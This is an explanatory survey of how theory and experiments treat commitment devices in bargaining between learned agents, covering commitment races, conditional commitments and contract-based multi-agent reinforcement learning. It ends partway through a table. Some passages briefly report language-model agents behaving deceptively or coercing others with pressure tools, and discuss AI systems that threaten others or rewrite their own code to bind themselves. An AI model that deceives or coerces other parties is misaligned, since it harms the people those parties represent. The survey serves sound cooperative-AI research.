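# How learned agents behave when offered commitment devices in bargaining games

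## Bargaining games, commitment devices and the three outcomes at issue

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from an agreement settle which agreement to make. Economists and mathematicians have studied bargaining formally since the middle of the twentieth century, and they observed early on that a bargainer can profit from giving up freedom of choice. For example, a buyer who can prove that they cannot pay more than a certain price for a house may well get it for that price. A commitment device is anything that binds a bargainer to a later action, or changes its payoffs so that it will take that action.

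Software agents now also bargain. Some learn by trial and error in simulated games, and others are language models that negotiate in ordinary prose. Researchers have given both kinds commitment devices, or weaker substitutes such as unenforced announcements, and recorded what they do. One agent might commit early to demanding a large share, leaving the other to accept the rest. The two might instead agree on a rule for dividing things, or both might refuse to give way and get nothing.

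### Dividing ten units

Suppose that A and B can share 10 units of something if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they do not. Each player's disagreement payoff is then zero, and the surplus, which is their total gain from agreeing, is 10. (If A could get 2 units elsewhere, the surplus would be only 8.) A prefers a 6–4 split to a 4–6 split, B prefers the reverse, and both prefer either split to nothing. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other outcome gives one player more without giving another less. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the parties rank differently.

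Such a game has no obvious solution, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). At any split in the range, at least one side would have accepted less rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. Each player's best demand depends on what it expects the other to accept, and the other reasons the same way.

Three standard games model this situation. In the ultimatum game, a proposer names a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In a meta-analysis of 75 experimental results, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. By contrast, a responder who cares only about its own payoff should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should keep nearly everything.

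In the Nash demand game, which goes back to *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), both players state a demand at the same time. If the demands total no more than the 10 units available, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 form an equilibrium, whether 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, because asking for more would leave both players with their disagreement payoffs, and asking for less would only reduce a player's own share.

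In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Schelling described how commitment works in a similar contest over right of way. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other realises this, the other has to yield.

### Commit or wait

A commitment device turns the ten-unit problem into something close to Chicken. Suppose each player can either bind itself to a demand of 7 or wait. A player who waits can still adapt, so it takes the remaining 3 if the other has committed. If both wait, they split the ten units evenly. If both commit, their demands add up to 14, which is more than the 10 available. The table gives A's payoff first.

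| | B commits to 7 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 7 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| A waits | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

Only the two cells in which exactly one player commits are stable. Richer models can produce harsher outcomes. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model (*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, 2008), when commitments are cheap and never fail, either one player takes the whole surplus or conflict is likely.

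Aggressive early commitment means binding oneself to a demand for more than an equal or otherwise fair share before the other side can do the same. In the table, a player who does this gets 7 if it works.

A fair convention is a shared rule for dividing the surplus that both agents follow and expect the other to follow. In the simplest example, both agents wait and split the surplus evenly. In another, they toss a coin and the winner commits, which also gives each player 5 on average. An observer who saw only one round of the coin-toss rule would see a 7–3 split and might mistake it for aggression, so it often takes many rounds to distinguish a fair convention from aggression.

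Deadlock means that both agents hold to incompatible demands and receive their disagreement payoffs. It can happen even when neither agent is greedy. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players must pick the same one of two options or get nothing. The first option gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. An agent whose designer wanted the largest total will insist on the first, and an agent whose designer wanted to protect the worse-off player will insist on the second. Both then get nothing, although each is following a respectable principle of fairness. This difficulty doesn't appear in the ten-unit problem because A and B are in identical positions there, so every impartial principle leads to the same choice.

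Among people, the availability of a commitment device does not determine which of the three outcomes follows. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had participants divide 12 euros in an ultimatum game in which a failed deal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with none. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most asked for about half or slightly more. When both sides could commit simultaneously, the commitments clustered more tightly around the even split. In the late rounds, almost no surplus was wasted in either version with commitment, while players of the plain ultimatum game kept losing money to rejected offers. So people who could have used the device aggressively mostly used it to maintain a fair convention. Learned agents may behave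 differently, since they may not share the participants' sense of what is fair.

### Kinds of commitment device

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, distinguish unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can use alone, from multilateral ones, which require the consent of several. They call a commitment unconditional if the agent will take the action regardless, and conditional if the action depends on what others do or on some event. They also distinguish "hard" devices, which remove options, from "soft" ones, which change the payoffs.

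Burning one's boats is a hard device. Schelling's essay gives an example of a soft one. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who can see the bet knows this. But the seller can look for the third party and pay to have the buyer released from the bet.

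In bargaining, it matters a good deal whether a commitment device can express a threat. Schelling was mainly interested in threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out when the time came, because doing so would hurt both sides. Such a threat is credible only if the other side has reason to believe the threatener will carry it out anyway, and a commitment device can provide that reason.

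Unilateral unconditional commitments, such as the demand for 7, are the easiest to make. The demand lets a player make a single threat, "7 for me or nothing for either of us", which is all an aggressive early commitment requires. The player cannot use it to threaten further harm if the other side refuses.

A unilateral conditional commitment can support either cooperation or threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A player who can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates removes this problem. But a player could also commit to a threat such as "I will wreck the project unless you accept 1 unit". Dafoe and colleagues point out that people find conditional commitments hard to construct, since they involve binding oneself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. This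 may be easier for software, because programs can show each other their source code and act on what they read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews work of this kind, including studies in which language-model agents that could inspect each other's programs showed both cooperative and deceptive behaviour.

Whether a commitment counts as conditional depends partly on the game. A responder who binds herself to reject any offer below 7 has made a conditional commitment, but it has the same effect as an unconditional demand for 7 in the demand game.

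Multilateral devices are mostly contracts. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built a clear example for reinforcement learners. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The agents carry out the plan if all of them commit, and otherwise each acts freely. A consensual contract like this cannot contain a threat against someone who has not signed it. It may include penalties, as legal contracts do, but only if the party who would suffer them has accepted them.

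There are borderline cases here too. Dafoe and colleagues mention the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which US states each promise to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Each promise is unilateral and conditional, but together they work like a treaty.

Side payments are transfers of reward that depend on what someone does. A promise to pay the other player for accepting a deal is an inducement, and it leaves that player no worse off. A fine on the other player is a threat if one side can impose it alone, and an ordinary contract term if both must agree to it. A side payment can also go to an outsider, as in the house buyer's bet, which he uses to make his own refusal credible.

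Mediators are third parties, often programs, that recommend actions to the players or act on their behalf. In the versions that Zhu and colleagues describe, the mediator acts for the welfare of the group, and each agent can ignore it. A mediator can threaten players who opt out if its rules include a punishment for doing so, but the designer writes those rules, so one bargainer cannot use the threat against another to win a larger share.

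### Where a bargaining policy comes from

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reinforcement learner usually starts with a policy that is close to random. It plays the game many thousands of times for a numerical reward, and after each batch of games the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. What the agent learns depends heavily on the partner it trains with. In the 7/3 game, if the partner mostly waits, the agent earns about 7 by committing and about 5 by waiting, so training pushes it towards committing. If the partner mostly commits, the agent earns almost nothing by committing and about 3 by waiting, so it learns to wait.

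How much we can learn from a fair outcome also depends on the reward. Zhu and colleagues had each agent maximise its own long-run return. Other researchers write a fairness rule into the training objective, which makes a fair outcome much less informative because the designer built it in.

A language model acquires its policy less directly. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, including a lot of human haggling and a fair amount of game theory, and then train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Most models never receive a payoff from the game a researcher asks them to play, so how they play depends on habits from training and on the prompt.

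A prompt can act as a commitment device. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language-model agents arrange a meeting for their principals, the people they act for. In the coercion condition, the first agent's instructions forbade it to concede its preferred slot or propose an alternative, and gave it two tools for pressuring the other agent. Nearly every deal landed on that slot, and 44.7% of runs ended with no deal. When one particular model was the second agent, 83% did. All of these failed runs hit an eight-turn limit, which the researchers had mistakenly set lower than in the other treatment conditions, so some might have ended in agreement given more turns. Even so, the pattern matches the top row of the 7/3 table. The experimenter imposed this commitment through the instructions, which is easy to confuse with a model choosing to bind itself.

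Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, or agents built on different models. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get the maximum score. Agents from different runs have settled on different levers, so they fail when paired.

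The levers involve no conflict of interest, but bargaining does. If two training runs of the 7/3 game each end with one agent that always commits and one that always waits, the agents never deadlock within their own run, but the two committers always deadlock when paired with each other. Stastny and colleagues expect the real world to look more like cross-play, with different companies training their negotiating systems separately and releasing them without coordinating first.

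### Races and consent

In a commitment race, each agent gains by committing first. Both therefore rush to commit, and they may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

Schelling had the mechanism in 1956. He imagined two people who bargain by letter, where an offer becomes final once its author signs it but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, and then there is no sale. The name comes from a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, *The Commitment Races problem*, which is about advanced AI systems. In that post "first" does not refer to the clock. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment before it has made its own. (A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, disputes that the agents would be under such time pressure.)

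Suppose instead that a demand for 7 in the 7/3 game binds only if the other player signs it. If A asks B to sign and accept 3 units, B will decline, because B can go back to the even split. A therefore gains nothing by asking early.

The same reasoning holds for consensual contracts generally. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from another through threats or force, and they ask whether devices such as legal contracts favour cooperation more than unilateral devices do. Between two players, contracts do in one respect, because refusing to sign leaves the original game in place, so the contract itself cannot penalise refusal.

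Players can consent to unfair terms. If the rules let A make one final contract offer, and B gets nothing without a contract, B may sign a contract that gives it only one unit. This is the ultimatum game again, and A's advantage comes from making the final offer. Two players can also consent to a contract that harms a third.

In much of the research on negotiating agents, the agents cannot bind themselves in advance. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) observes that in a large fraction of this work, offers stay non-binding until the other side accepts. When an experiment does include a commitment device, the first thing to check is whether an agent can use it without the other side's consent. A device that needs consent cannot be used to coerce, so an experiment that offers only such devices may produce generous contracts, lopsided ones or no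 contract, but it cannot produce a race to commit first. In such an experiment, an agent that would use a unilateral device on its first move can behave exactly like one that would never use it.

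## What theory predicts when bargainers can bind themselves

When a commitment device needs no consent from the other side, bargainers may race to commit first. Economists have worked out in some detail what self-interested players should do with such a device. People do not always follow these predictions, as the 12-euro experiment showed, but without the predictions it is hard to tell whether an agent that demands 7 units out of 10 is unusually aggressive or just playing well.

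### When only one side can commit

Suppose A can commit, and B sees the commitment before choosing its best response. In the 7/3 game, A commits and B settles for 3.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general version of this. Their leader commits to a strategy, which may be mixed (a choice among actions with fixed probabilities), and the follower makes a best reply. As a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its equilibrium payoffs when both players move at once. The basic reason is that the leader can commit to the strategy it uses in its favourite equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the follower then has no better reply than the one it makes there. The result compares sets of payoffs because the follower may have several equally good replies and may not pick the one the leader prefers.

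Being able to commit to a random choice between actions can matter a lot. A penalty taker who has to announce a corner will have the shot saved, but announcing that a coin toss will pick the corner doesn't help the goalkeeper. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* examines leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions, and finds that some menus of commitments leave the leader worse off than any equilibrium of the simultaneous game would. So offering an agent two or three ready-made commitments does not necessarily help it. This problem doesn't arise in the 7/3 game, because A does best by committing to a single action.

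When only responders could commit in the 12-euro experiment, they used this power less aggressively than proposers used theirs in the plain ultimatum game, although the incentives are the same, as Chlaß and Miettinen point out.

### When both sides can commit

If both players have the device and decide at the same time whether to commit, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one player commits and the other waits, but the rules of the game don't determine which player should wait. If the players have no way to settle this, the natural prediction is the third equilibrium, in which each player commits at random with the same probability.

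Let p be the probability that B commits. If A commits, it gets 7 when B waits and nothing when B commits, so it expects 7(1 − p). If A waits, it gets 3 when B commits and 5 when B waits, so it expects 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. A will randomise only if the two are equal:

7 − 7p = 5 − 2p, which gives p = 0.4.

The game is symmetric, so A also commits with probability 0.4. Both commit 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), exactly one commits 48% of the time, and both wait 36% of the time. Each player expects 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 units. If neither had the device, they would split the ten units evenly, 5 each. The device lowers their combined expected payoff by 1.6 units because 16% of the time both commit and lose all ten.

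The same calculation works for any demand d between 5 and 10. Each player commits with probability (d − 5)/5 and expects d(10 − d)/5.

| Demand | Each player commits | Deadlock | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

A device that would bring its only owner 9 units is therefore worth very little when both players have it.

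Whether learning agents would reach this mixture depends on how they train. If a single policy plays against copies of itself, committing earns more than waiting when the policy commits less than 40% of the time, and earns less when it commits more often, so training pushes the rate towards 40%. Two separate learners tend to move away from the mixture. If B commits slightly less than 40% of the time, A gains by committing more, which gives B a reason to commit even less, until A always commits and B always waits. The same game can therefore end in deadlock 16% of the time or never, depending on whether the two players share a policy.

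### Choosing how much to demand

So far the demand has been fixed in advance, but in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model the players choose it and incur a small cost for committing. Pei (2025) restates their argument in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. Suppose the players would split the ten units evenly if neither committed. Committing to 5 or less is then not worth the cost, because a player who waits gets at least as much and saves the cost. Once both players know that neither will commit to 5 or less, each can see that a commitment to more than 5 will succeed only against an opponent who is waiting, and that there is no reason to demand only 7 from such an opponent.

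For example, a player could commit to demanding 7 of the ten units, or could commit to demanding all ten with 70% probability and otherwise wait. If the opponent waits, the second plan yields an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 units, compared with 7 for the first. If the opponent has committed, the first plan yields nothing, while the second does no worse and 30% of the time avoids the cost of committing.

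Any player who commits therefore demands the whole surplus. This leaves three equilibria: A takes everything, B takes everything, or both players commit nearly all the time. If committing costs 0.1 units, each player in the third equilibrium waits 2% of the time, the surplus is lost about 96% of the time, and each player's expected payoff is 0.1 units.

Ellingsen and Miettinen found that unreliable commitments can do more damage than reliable ones. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, and attempts cost little enough, the only surviving outcome is that both players try for everything, and conflict occurs with probability q². Suppose q = 0.9 and B tries for everything. B's commitment holds 90% of the time, and A then gets nothing whatever it does, so only the other 10% of cases matter to A's decision. In those, waiting brings A 5 units, while an attempt to commit brings 9.5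 on average (10 if it holds and 5 if it fails). Over all cases, the attempt is worth 0.45 units more than waiting, so A makes it if it costs less than that. B reasons in the same way, so 81% of the time both commitments hold and the players reach no agreement. If B's commitment were certain to hold, A would gain nothing from the attempt and would give way. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that this result depends on players being able to attempt commitments only before the negotiations start.

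Vincent Crawford had reached a related conclusion in 1982. In his model, which is the starting point for *On the Limits of Disagreement* (Dutta, 2010), two bargainers simultaneously choose whether to attempt a commitment and what to commit to. Each then privately learns their own cost of backing down and decides whether to do so. According to the summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), every equilibrium involves some possibility of disagreement when high costs are unlikely. Disagreement remains possible because, although low costs make it easier to back down, they also make it tempting to attempt a commitment. Each bargainer expects that the other will probably be able to back down, and occasionally neither can.

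In all these models, the players lose the surplus even though each makes its best available choice. Deadlock in an experiment is therefore not enough to show that the agents reasoned badly.

### Weak commitments and precedents

Theory often predicts milder outcomes when commitments can lapse, or when players can concede at a penalty. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments expire at random and players can make new ones. The players open with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment expires, so they reach agreement late. The faster commitments expire, the more equal the terms. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, players may or may not turn out to be bound by what they announced. As both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution. With equal bargaining power, this is the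 division that maximises the product of the two players' gains, which is 5 and 5 in the ten-unit problem.

In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the strength of a commitment depends on the demands themselves, because they affect the penalty for conceding. The opponent has room to give way to a modest demand but little to lose by holding firm against an extreme one. Players who can renegotiate agree immediately in this model. When the penalty for conceding is very large, they divide the gains in a fixed proportion, a rule known as the Kalai solution.

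Predictions are less definite when some bargainers are stubborn by nature and others can imitate them. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) finds that any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium when stubborn players are rare, and that bargaining ends either immediately or after a long delay when they are common.

An announcement that an agent can later take back is more like Tatur's weak commitments than Schelling's enforceable bet. When agents can make only such announcements, the theory predicts roughly moderate demands, and we can infer little from those demands about what the same agents would do with a binding device.

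Pei studies a different softening influence, the precedent each deal sets for the next. Two players divide a new surplus in every period. Each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a share of anywhere from half to the whole. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's surplus. If both players stay flexible, they repeat the last successful division. An extra unit is worth less to a player who already has a lot, so the even split produces the largest total benefit.

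If the fallback division does not depend on what the players do, Pei gets the one-shot result again, and nobody commits to less than the whole surplus. When precedent matters, in the equilibrium that Pei constructs, a player who takes the whole surplus once can expect to keep nearly all of it from then on, and a player who gives way once can expect almost nothing. This makes demanding everything more tempting, but it also makes staying flexible more dangerous, so both players commit to exactly half in almost every period. A player bound to half cannot give way and accept less, and an opponent who demands everything gets nothing that period. Each player must still demand everything once in a while, because otherwise the other would stop committing to half. As the players become more patient and the cost of committing falls, the probability that each commits to half approaches 1.

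Pei proves that such equilibria exist, but not that players will find them, and the same game also has wasteful equilibria. Still, the result changes how to interpret an agent that commits at the first opportunity in a repeated game. If the agent commits to demanding half, it may be defending a fair convention, so an observer needs to look at the size of the demand as well as its timing.

### Conditional commitments

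Conditional commitments can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma where, as Zhu and colleagues note, unconditional ones cannot. But defining them takes care. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match what the other does, their promises do not determine whether they both cooperate or both defect.

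Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In their model, each player chooses a device, such as a program or an instructed agent, that picks an action for every device the opponent might have chosen. One of their examples is a divorce in which both sides can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer always fights, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Neither side can do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, and if both do, they cooperate.

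Their theorem covers all two-player games with finitely many actions. With a rich enough set of devices, any feasible pair of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The players may also decline to commit.

In the 7/3 game that minimum is 3, because the worst B can do to A is to commit, and A can then get 3 by waiting. Suppose both players adopt the rule "wait if the other player has the same rule, and otherwise commit to 7". Both wait, and each gets 5. A player who switches to any other rule faces a commitment to 7 and gets at most 3. The players avoid deadlock without having to trust each other.

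The theorem also supports lopsided rules. A's rule might call for a lottery in which A commits and B waits three times out of four, with the roles reversed the rest of the time. A then expects 6 units and B expects 4. (Kalai and colleagues use joint lotteries, which neither player can rig alone, for games in which no single pair of actions gives both players enough.) If B adopts any rule but the matching one, A's rule commits A to 7. The matching rules form an equilibrium, since B prefers 4 to the 3 it could get by deviating. But the players can disagree about rules just as they can about demands. If B adopts the mirror image, with 6 for B and 4 for A, each rule counts the other as a violation, so both players commit to 7 and get nothing.

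A more tolerant rule could accept several standards of fairness and choose among them at random. But a player who expects the other side to be tolerant has a reason to be less tolerant itself.

Conditional commitments can also help when bargainers have private information. A seller may be willing to reveal its true costs only to a buyer who is bound not to exploit that information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* presents examples in which players can reach an efficient outcome with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure. Zhu and colleagues object that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

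### The commitment-race argument

In most of the models above, the players choose commitments at a set moment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo considers agents that also choose when to commit. The argument starts from agents that act entirely on expected consequences and do not care how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten others whom they expect to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo also calls them cowards because they will give in to a credible threat if refusing would leave them worse off, unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

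Such an agent loses the race if it is still thinking when it learns of the other's commitment. Both agents would benefit if both learned more before binding themselves, but each has a reason to stop learning and commit early, when it knows least. Kokotajlo answers the objection that clever agents would never make such foolish commitments by arguing that they may make them before they have had time to think them through.

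Kokotajlo also explains why AI systems might be more prone to this than people. A program can bind itself by altering its own code, and may find it easier to prove that it has done so. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against and less restrained by concern for reputation. In the post's main example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand beyond the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives the players gains in proportion to the most each could have hoped for. Both commitments were meant as defences, but they lock the two systems into a war when they meet years later. Kokotajlo is not certain that any of this is a big problem, but thinks it deserves much more thought.

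### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has worked on decision theory, replied that a race of this kind needs somebody who gives in. Suppose ten units are at stake, the responder thinks 5 each is fair, and the other side demands 6. The responder can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 units, the amount it would have got by asking for 5. Committing earlier doesn't help, because the responder's rule doesn't depend on who committed first. Similarly, the responder would accept a demand for 7 just under 71% of the time and a demand for 9 just under 56% of the time.

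If both players in the 7/3 game follow this rule whenever they wait, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. If the other player waits, waiting brings 5 units and committing to 7 now brings slightly less. If the other player commits, waiting brings about 2.1 units on average and committing still brings nothing.

This protection lowers the responder's expected payoff when it faces a demand for 6, from the 4 units it would get by accepting to about 3.3 under the rule. Once the demand has been made, an agent that considers only the consequences from that point on would drop the rule and accept. The refusal rule is therefore itself a conditional commitment, and it deters only those who expect it. Kokotajlo largely accepted Yudkowsky's point for agents that deserve to be called rational, but was less confident that the AI systems people build will be like that.

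Accepting a demand for 6 slightly less than 83% of the time also deters it only by a small margin, because the demander still expects almost 5 units. If one responder in ten always accepts, demanding 6 yields an average of about 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.1 units, which is better than 5. To prevent that, the other responders would have to accept less than about 81% of the time. That is a small correction, but it requires them to know roughly how many others always accept.

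Disagreement about fairness is more serious. Suppose A can use all 10 units, but B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, because the most A could get is twice the most B could get. If A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, B believes in the Nash standard, and each commits rigidly to its own fair share, their demands total 11.67 and they deadlock every time.

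Yudkowsky's rule does much better than that. When A asks for 6.67, B accepts just under 75% of the time, so A's expected payoff is just under 5. When B asks for 5, A considers 3.33 to be B's fair share and accepts just under 67% of the time. Between a quarter and a third of deals fail, even though neither side asks for more than it considers fair. Fewer deals fail when the two sides' standards of fairness are closer. If A considered 5.5 its fair share and asked for that, B would accept about 91% of the time.

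The arithmetic can't settle whose standard of fairness should give way. B's refusals are meant to ensure that A gains nothing by asking for more than 5. But A can use the same method against B's standard, refusing more often the further it lies from A's own. Each would then be trying to change the other's standard by lowering the payoff from holding it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid this contest. They may, but that is a prediction about how such agents will reason, and it needs support beyond the calculation with 5/6. The reply works well where the parties are in identical positions, but elsewhere it reduces the damage without removing the cause.

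### Timing and verification

A commitment changes the other side's behaviour only if the other side knows about it. Schelling observed that a commitment the other side doesn't know about is a needless loss of flexibility. He also noticed that a bargainer who is known to be unreachable may have an advantage, because no announcement can deter him from making his own commitment. Similarly, a software agent that cannot yet prove its own commitment might refuse to inspect the other agent's, so that the other cannot influence it by committing to an aggressive demand. But if both agents do this, they may commit without seeing each other's commitments, as Schelling's letter writers did.

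When agents can inspect each other's code, bargaining proper starts once each knows which decision procedure the other has settled on. Before then, an agent has options besides making a rigid demand or not committing at all. It can bind itself in part, for example by ruling out any deal that gives it less than half while leaving the rest open. It can also delegate the negotiation to a successor trained to follow a particular standard of fairness, or wait to bind itself until it has thought longer or has better means of proof.

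The procedure can also respond to the partner. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. It would take all ten units from a program that always yields, split them evenly with a copy of itself, and deadlock with a program committed to demanding 7. A researcher who tested it with only one of these partners could easily mistake the result for how it behaves in general.

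### When to expect each outcome

- Theory predicts aggressive early commitment when one side can bind itself first, the other side can see this, and the other side cares only about its own payoff. If the device is a contract that needs consent, the advantage belongs to whoever makes the final proposal.
- A fair convention is possible when the same players meet repeatedly and each deal sets a precedent, or when both sides can make conditional commitments and already agree on what is fair. Weak commitments also favour moderate terms, and so do commitments that expire quickly, though agreement may come late.
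- Deadlock is likely when both sides can commit cheaply without seeing what the other has done, and more so if they choose their own demands and their commitments sometimes fail. It can also occur between agents that want only a fair share, if they have bound themselves to different standards of fairness.

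## Reinforcement learners with contracts that need everyone's consent

When a contract binds only the agents that accept it, in theory whoever makes the final proposal has the advantage. Since about 2020, researchers have let reinforcement learners use such contracts, mainly to test whether selfish agents can use them to cooperate. The agents can, often with large gains. The experiments show much less about how agents divide those gains, because in several of them the rules fixed the division before training began.

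### Adding a contract stage

These experiments mostly start from a Markov game, in which several agents act, each receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and their actions. In a contract stage before they act, an agent can propose a contract, and the others can accept or refuse it. The environment enforces the contract if every party accepts; otherwise, everyone plays the original game.

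The environment can enforce a contract by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero. It can also let the agents act freely, then transfer reward between them based on their actions or fine any agent that breaks its promise.

Agents receive no reward for signing itself, so they learn to sign only if signing raises their reward in the game. Early in training, they play almost at random and cannot make good use of a contract, so they may learn to refuse contracts before they learn to benefit from them.

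### Alliances against a third player

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of games in which one player's gain is always someone else's loss. With three players, two can profit by working together against the third, but each ally may do better by betraying the other. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma, and they found one in 54% of 1,000 simple three-player games generated at random.

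One example is a matching game with three players and two possible actions. A player whose choice differs from the other two loses, and the other two share the prize. If one player always repeats the same action, the others should both choose the opposite action and take half the prize each. Ordinary learners instead increasingly copied the repeating player, which gave each of the three a third of the prize.

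The main experiment used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it equally. Two players who swap chips will beat the third and get half the prize each. But a player who has just received a chip does better to throw its own away than to give one back, so self-interested players who cannot make binding promises should never give anything. Three independent learners stopped giving, and each got a third of the prize. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's moves, the copied player learned to give, which showed that the learner could respond to reciprocity even though the three learners could not create it by themselves.

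Hughes and colleagues then added contracts. At every step, each player could name a partner, an action for the partner to take and an action to take in return. If two players made identical offers, the environment enforced them. When two of the three players could use contracts, those two consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could, no pair formed a permanent alliance. The players' rewards fluctuated during training as they competed for partners. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

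The third player did not consent to this and ended up with nothing. It would have received a third of the prize if nobody had been able to sign contracts.

The competition for partners also resembles a commitment race more than anything in the two-player experiments does, since each player wants to be in an alliance before the other two form one. But the players make their offers simultaneously, and an offer binds no one until another player makes the same offer, so an agent cannot bind itself first and leave the others to adapt. The game also limits how unequal an alliance can be, because tied winners share the prize equally whatever they agreed.

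In a second version, the players could break their contracts. A player had six steps to do what it had promised, and lost 1 unit of reward if it failed. Agents could avoid this penalty by keeping their promises or by never signing, and never signing is much easier to learn. To counter this, Hughes and colleagues made the agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts in which both sides threw their chips away, and only later discovered the value of exchanging them. They gave fewer chips than agents with unbreakable contracts did, probably because they still broke some promises.

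### Who gets the surplus

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), first titled *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied contracts that move reward between agents. One agent proposes a rule for payments, such as a fine for polluting, and every other agent can veto it. If nobody vetoes it, the payments become part of the game.

Their central theorem is that if every agent can observe the full state of the game and the proposer has a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by deviating at any point in the game, so empty threats have no effect.

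The reason is simple, and it also determines who benefits. An agent with a veto will not accept less than it would get without a contract. The proposer therefore has to leave it that much, but has no reason to leave it any more. Everything else goes to the proposer, who for that reason wants the total to be as large as possible:

proposer's payoff = largest possible total − what the others would get without a contract

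In the ten-unit problem, where the other player gets nothing without a deal, the proposer takes all 10 units under a contract that is fully efficient but as unequal as possible.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a contract can do this. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Without a contract both players defect, for a total of −4. Mutual cooperation would bring the total to −2, so the surplus is 2 units. The table compares two contracts that A might propose, with A's payoff first.

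| | No contract | A defector pays the other player 2 | The same fine, and B also pays A 1 on signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Only B defects | −3, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −3 |
| Only A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −1 | −1, −2 |
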